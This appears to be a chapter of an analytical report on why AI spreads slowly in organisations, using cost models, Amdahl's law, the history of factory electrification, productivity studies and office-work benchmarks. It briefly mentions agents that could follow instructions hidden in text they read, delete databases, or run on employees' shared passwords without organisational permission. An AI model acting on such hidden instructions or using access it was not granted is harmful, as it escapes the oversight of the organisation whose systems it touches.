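Connecting a model is now fairly easy, thanks to standard connectors and vendors who offer to do it for free, but controls have not kept up. In the survey Coker reports, 98% of organisations had a policy on using AI, but only 56% backed it with comprehensive technical controls. Also, 56% said that agents acting on employees' behalf fell outside their existing controls, rising to 70% among technology and telecoms companies. This was a vendor's survey, so the figures may overstate the problem. But the joint guidance from six agencies, which have nothing to sell, also describes current methods for securing agents as immature.

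An engineer can tell within minutes whether a connector retrieves the right invoice, but it takes far longer to show that an agent will almost never do something disastrous. To be 95% confident that an agent destroys data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a company would have to observe about 30,000 tasks in which it destroys none (roughly 3 divided by the rate). Those tasks would have to resemble the agent's real work, and even then they would reveal little about how it would respond to a deliberate attack. When the vendor changes the model, much of that evidence no longer applies.

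Some connected programs are easier to control. INSPIRE's prompts and PUFF both took data from hospital computers, but each did one narrow job and left the final decision to a person. Neither could follow an instruction hidden in a note or delete a database.

When an agent reads text from outsiders and can act on it, connecting it safely to an organisation's systems is much harder than just connecting it. For a narrow tool that only advises, most of the work is still in making the connection and keeping the advice accurate. An organisation can therefore make the problem easier by giving a model less to do, but the model is then less useful. Leaving the model unconnected does not avoid the problem if employees respond by pasting the same data into personal accounts.

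## Economic arguments for and against integration as the bottleneck

An employee who pastes a document into a personal chatbot has judged, at least roughly, that the answer is worth the effort. MYCIN's developers expected doctors to decide that a session at a terminal was not worth it. One simple model can cover both decisions, because each weighs the value of the help against the time it takes.

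### What a consultation is worth

Let p be the chance, as the professional sees it, that consulting a tool will change a decision for the better. Let V be the value of that change, and c the net time the tool takes. The professional consults the tool only if

p × V > c

Both sides must be measured in the same unit, and minutes of the professional's own time are suitable. V is then the most time a doctor would give up to get the better decision.

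| | MYCIN | ONCOCIN | PUFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent using it | 45 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes to check and sign (assumed) |
| Time saved | None | 5 minutes of paperwork (assumed) | 5 minutes of dictation (assumed) |
| Net time, c | 45 minutes | 1 minute | −3 minutes |
| Chance of a better decision, p | 5% (assumed) | 4% (assumed) | 1% (assumed) |
| Value of a better decision, V | 300 minutes (assumed) | 60 minutes (assumed) | 60 minutes (assumed) |
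| p × V | 15 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Worth using? | No | Yes | Yes |

The 45-minute figure is within the range MYCIN's developers gave for busy periods, and 6 minutes is the middle of the range for ONCOCIN. On these numbers, MYCIN's advice is worth far more than the other two programs' advice, yet MYCIN is the only one a doctor would refuse. PUFF would be worth using even if it never changed a decision.

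In this example, a link to the laboratory computers would not have persuaded the doctor to use MYCIN. If the link had shortened the session by a third (another assumption), it would still have taken 30 minutes, twice what the doctor would accept. The doctor's confidence matters just as much. A doctor who thought MYCIN had a 20% chance of improving the prescription would spend up to 60 minutes on the advice, and so would use the program even without the link. Judging by the 1972 survey of prescribing, the true chance may well have been that high for many doctors, but few of them believed it.

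A more accurate tool raises p, but p cannot exceed the share of decisions the professional would otherwise get wrong. If a doctor chooses badly in 10% of cases, a perfect MYCIN would be worth at most 30 minutes. Once a tool is near that limit, its makers can gain more users only by making it quicker to use, so integration should matter more as tools get better.

V is the value to the person deciding, so the model leaves out benefits to anyone else, such as the reduced antibiotic resistance expected from INSPIRE's prompts.

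### Speeding up half the work

Even a tool that everyone uses may do little for the organisation as a whole. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI can do half of a ten-day job ten times as fast, that half takes half a day instead of five days. The other half still takes five days, so the whole job takes 5.5 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast (10/5.5). Computer engineers know this calculation as Amdahl's law.

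| Share of work AI speeds up (f) | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

When f is 50%, making the model another ten times faster adds almost nothing, whereas extending the original model to 80% of the work doubles the gain. In the studies of software output, coding activity rose by 140% and releases by 30%. The formula would predict those figures if coding were about 40% of the work behind a release and everything else had stayed the same.

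The rest of the work rarely stays the same. If faster drafting gives reviewers 20% more to do, the untouched five days become six and the gain falls to about 1.5. A company can also remove a step, which the formula doesn't allow for.

The formula gives the same result whether a step stays slow because the model cannot reach the data, because the model does the step badly, or because the law requires a person to do it. It therefore does not show that integration in particular is the bottleneck. Economists have mostly turned to history to decide between these explanations.

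### Electric motors in old factories

In the late 1980s computers were widespread, but productivity was barely growing. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) that electricity had been just as slow to raise productivity at the same stage. The first central power stations opened in 1881, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Electrification did not raise productivity strongly until the 1920s.

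The reason was that factories were built around steam power. A steam engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Owners stacked several floors to limit the length of the shafts, and braced the walls to support the shafts' weight. When owners first bought electric motors, they mostly used them to turn sections of the same shafting, an arrangement called group drive, and left the building and the order of work unchanged.

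Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor. A factory could then be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order the work required, and staff could stop one section without shutting down the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers the extra output factories got from the same labour and capital more important than the energy that electricity saved.

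*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) shows the change in figures for American manufacturing. Output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a common cause is more likely than a run of separate inventions.

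Engineers understood electricity's potential by 1900, but owners had little reason to scrap steam plants that still worked. Electricity was also expensive until the utilities' rates fell after 1914–17, and architects and engineers had to learn the new design one building at a time.

If AI is similar, adding a model to an existing chain of forms and approvals is the equivalent of group drive. Connecting the model to existing systems would bring a modest gain, and the large gain would come only after the organisation redesigned its work. Redesign requires much more change than fitting a program into existing routines, which is what MYCIN's developers recommended.

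The comparison is imperfect because factories had a separate reason to reorganise. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time, and industrial wages rose 50–70% relative to other prices. David linked only about half of the acceleration to the new motors. Some technologies also do not need a rebuilt workplace. PUFF, for example, brought benefits almost at once in a laboratory that went on producing the same reports.

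Software also differs from factories in one way that could speed adoption and another that could slow it. A company can copy a better procedure to every branch overnight, which nobody could do with a building. But David noted that a firm's information structures do not wear out. The owner of a steam plant had to choose a replacement when it eventually fell apart, whereas a hospital can patch an awkward record system for decades without ever having to start again.

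### Investment that the accounts miss

A company adopting a technology like AI has to spend money on inventing procedures, training people and learning to manage the result. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official statistics miss most of what this spending produces. The company's accounts record the wages but don't count the new procedures and skills as an asset.

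Suppose a company with 100 staff sells £10 million of services a year. For two years, ten of the staff stop serving customers to tidy up records, rewrite procedures and train their colleagues. Sales fall to £9 million a year with the same number of staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although those ten people are building something useful. In the third year they return to their old jobs and sales reach £12 million. Measured productivity rises by a third, which exaggerates the improvement because part of the extra output is the return on two years of work that nobody counted as output. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

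Brynjolfsson and two colleagues used share prices to look for the hidden asset. If investors value a company at more than it would cost to replace its equipment and buildings, the difference may represent procedures and skills. After adjusting for investment connected with computers and software, they estimated that US productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. The effects for AI were small but growing in 2018.

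Share prices are an unreliable measure, since they also rise when a company gains market power or when investors are too optimistic. The bigger problem is that the J-curve theory is almost impossible to refute early on. A company that has spent two years on AI with nothing to show for it may be at the bottom of the curve, or it may have bought something that doesn't work, and its productivity figures would look the same in either case.

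### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of history to current AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable with electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They separate the invention of new methods, such as language models, the development of products, and people's decisions to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if models improve quickly.

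Safety is one of the limits. Prospect magazine reports two examples: tools that predict conditions such as sepsis often fail in real hospitals, and self-driving cars took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

However, the sepsis example does not fit the argument well. Epic's model performed badly, but hundreds of hospitals had installed it anyway, and OpenEvidence spread quickly with little evidence about how its answers affect patients. High stakes slow the work of finding out whether a tool is safe, but they evidently do not always slow adoption, because many organisations do not wait for the result.

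Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their position more precise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than capabilities will. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

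### Agents that bring their own connections

Much of the cost of integration has been paying programmers. Stanford's researchers could not justify linking MYCIN to the laboratory or rewriting it for cheaper machines, and a company today may not want to pay for a connector to a twenty-year-old billing program.

An agent can now write that connector for a fraction of the price. It can also work without a connector, and without any changes to the old billing program, by operating the program's screens as an employee would. Software sends the model a screenshot, the model chooses what to click or type, and the software carries out that action and sends a new screenshot, repeating until the task is finished.

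In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes what two Anthropic researchers hoped such agents would do by the end of 2026. A user would tell the agent to do their taxes. It would search their email, shopping orders and work messages, write to anyone who owed them an invoice, decide which costs were business expenses, ask about the doubtful ones and submit the form. In the time-cost model, c would fall almost to zero without any company integrating anything.

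Patel doubted that forecast. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which makes training slow. The internet also has far less material showing people using computers than it has ordinary text. Patel gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028.

### Patel's objection, then and now

In the same essay, Patel argued that large companies had been slow to use models because the models could not retain what they learned on the job, not because managers were "stodgy". Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small AI tools for the podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs. The human editors had started out imperfect too, but they noticed what worked and improved. A model could pick up Patel's preferences during a session but lost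 them when the session ended.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next pupil a page of notes. Better notes would not teach anyone to play. Patel kept a human working on the transcripts, and guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared.

Patel's experience is better evidence than it may seem, because lack of integration can hardly have been the obstacle. He owned the business, had all the files, needed nobody's permission and badly wanted the tools to work. But his is one small media company, and a bank would face obstacles that he didn't.

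The line between performance and integration is also less clear here than Patel suggests. Some of what the editors learned was information nobody had written down, and a company could write down more of it. Patel answers that a summary loses too much. Claude Code sometimes reversed an improvement it had made earlier with Patel's team because its summary of the session left out the reason for the improvement.

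Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. But Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still maintains that poor learning holds models back at work. Patel says of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor."

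The speed of progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. A computer can score results in AI research, as it can in mathematics, so Patel expects AI to become very good at AI research and then to find whatever current models lack. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI will become that good at research. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones, and in their first tests expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents had written. So neither side thinks current models can do every job that better integration would open to them.

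### Tests on office work

*ShellBench* (2026) describes several benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, that now imitate office work. In GDPval, experts compare the work of models with that of professionals in 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, each with many files to search. AutomationBench covers 600 workflows in 47 simulated applications. Agents must follow company rules and work with data that includes misleading records, and they are graded on whether they leave everything in the right state.

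APEX-Agents reports how often an agent succeeds at a task in all eight attempts, which is a strict standard. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and one that succeeds 99% of the time does so 92% of the time. But a company runs payroll every month, so it should care more about this figure than about the best single attempt.

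*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (May 2026) describes the most advanced agents of the time as still performing poorly, even on simplified workplace tasks. Models have improved a lot since, so this is weak evidence about late 2026. The paper also cites a survey by the cloud company DigitalOcean in which 49% of businesses named the cost of running models as the main obstacle to using more agents. Cost is a separate obstacle from poor integration and limited ability, though it usually falls faster than either gets fixed.

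These benchmarks leave out much of what this argument is about. *OfficeTown* (2026) has 406 tasks from 23 simulated organisations, and gives the agent the files, tools and authorised access that each task requires. This is a sensible way to test skill, but a perfect score would show only what an agent can do after somebody has given it access. Of the seven sets of professional tasks that *ShellBench* lists, only AutomationBench includes any test of safety.

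Anthropic is a real workplace that has given AI agents access to its work. According to company figures that Patel cites, Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Six months is too short for the kind of rebuilding that factories went through, so better models probably account for most of the rise. Where AI already has access and permission, more capable models can evidently raise its share of the work very quickly.

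### Which barriers a better model can remove

| Barrier | What a more capable agent can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Data in another system | Read the screens or write a connector | Give it an account |
| Facts that nobody recorded | Ask a colleague, or listen to a meeting | Agree to answer, or to let it listen |
| An extra step for staff | Prepare the answer before anyone asks | Decide when it may interrupt or act |
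| Upkeep | Draft updates and repair its own software | Pay for this and approve the changes |
| Trust | Make fewer mistakes | Keep a record of mistakes and decide how many are too many |
| Liability | Make fewer mistakes | Settle who pays for the remaining ones |

The case for capable agents is convincing in the first row of the table and gets weaker further down. An agent that can use any software through its screen no longer needs a programmer to connect it, but it still needs a login, and skill alone is not a sufficient reason for a hospital to give it one.

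Greater capability should make it easier to get permission for an agent to act alone. As a rough example, suppose that having a person check an agent's action costs £5 and catches every mistake, and that an uncaught mistake costs £200. Letting the agent act alone is then cheaper if it errs in fewer than 2.5% of cases (5/200). About 120 consecutive cases without a mistake would show this with 95% confidence, and a busy office could collect them within a week.

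If a mistake costs £1 million, perhaps because it can kill a patient, the agent has to err less than once in 200,000 cases. Demonstrating this takes about 600,000 cases without a mistake. A hospital with 50 such cases a day would need 33 years to collect that evidence, even if the agent were good enough from the first day. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will spread slowly where errors are costly, at least among organisations that insist on evidence.

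Pooling records across a thousand hospitals would cut the 33 years to 12 days, provided that results from one hospital applied to the others and the vendor didn't replace the agent in the meantime. The first condition did not hold for Epic's sepsis model. Kapoor and colleagues take a similar view of drug testing. Clinical trials will still take years even if AI finds promising drugs faster, so they ask whether regulators could safely accept quicker methods. In both cases, shortening the delay requires action by a regulator or a group of hospitals.

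Staff may not wait for permission. An employee can give an agent their own password in a few seconds, and once an agent can use any software through its screen, the employee's time is almost the only cost left in the economic model. An organisation that has refused permission may then find that agents are already using its employees' accounts.
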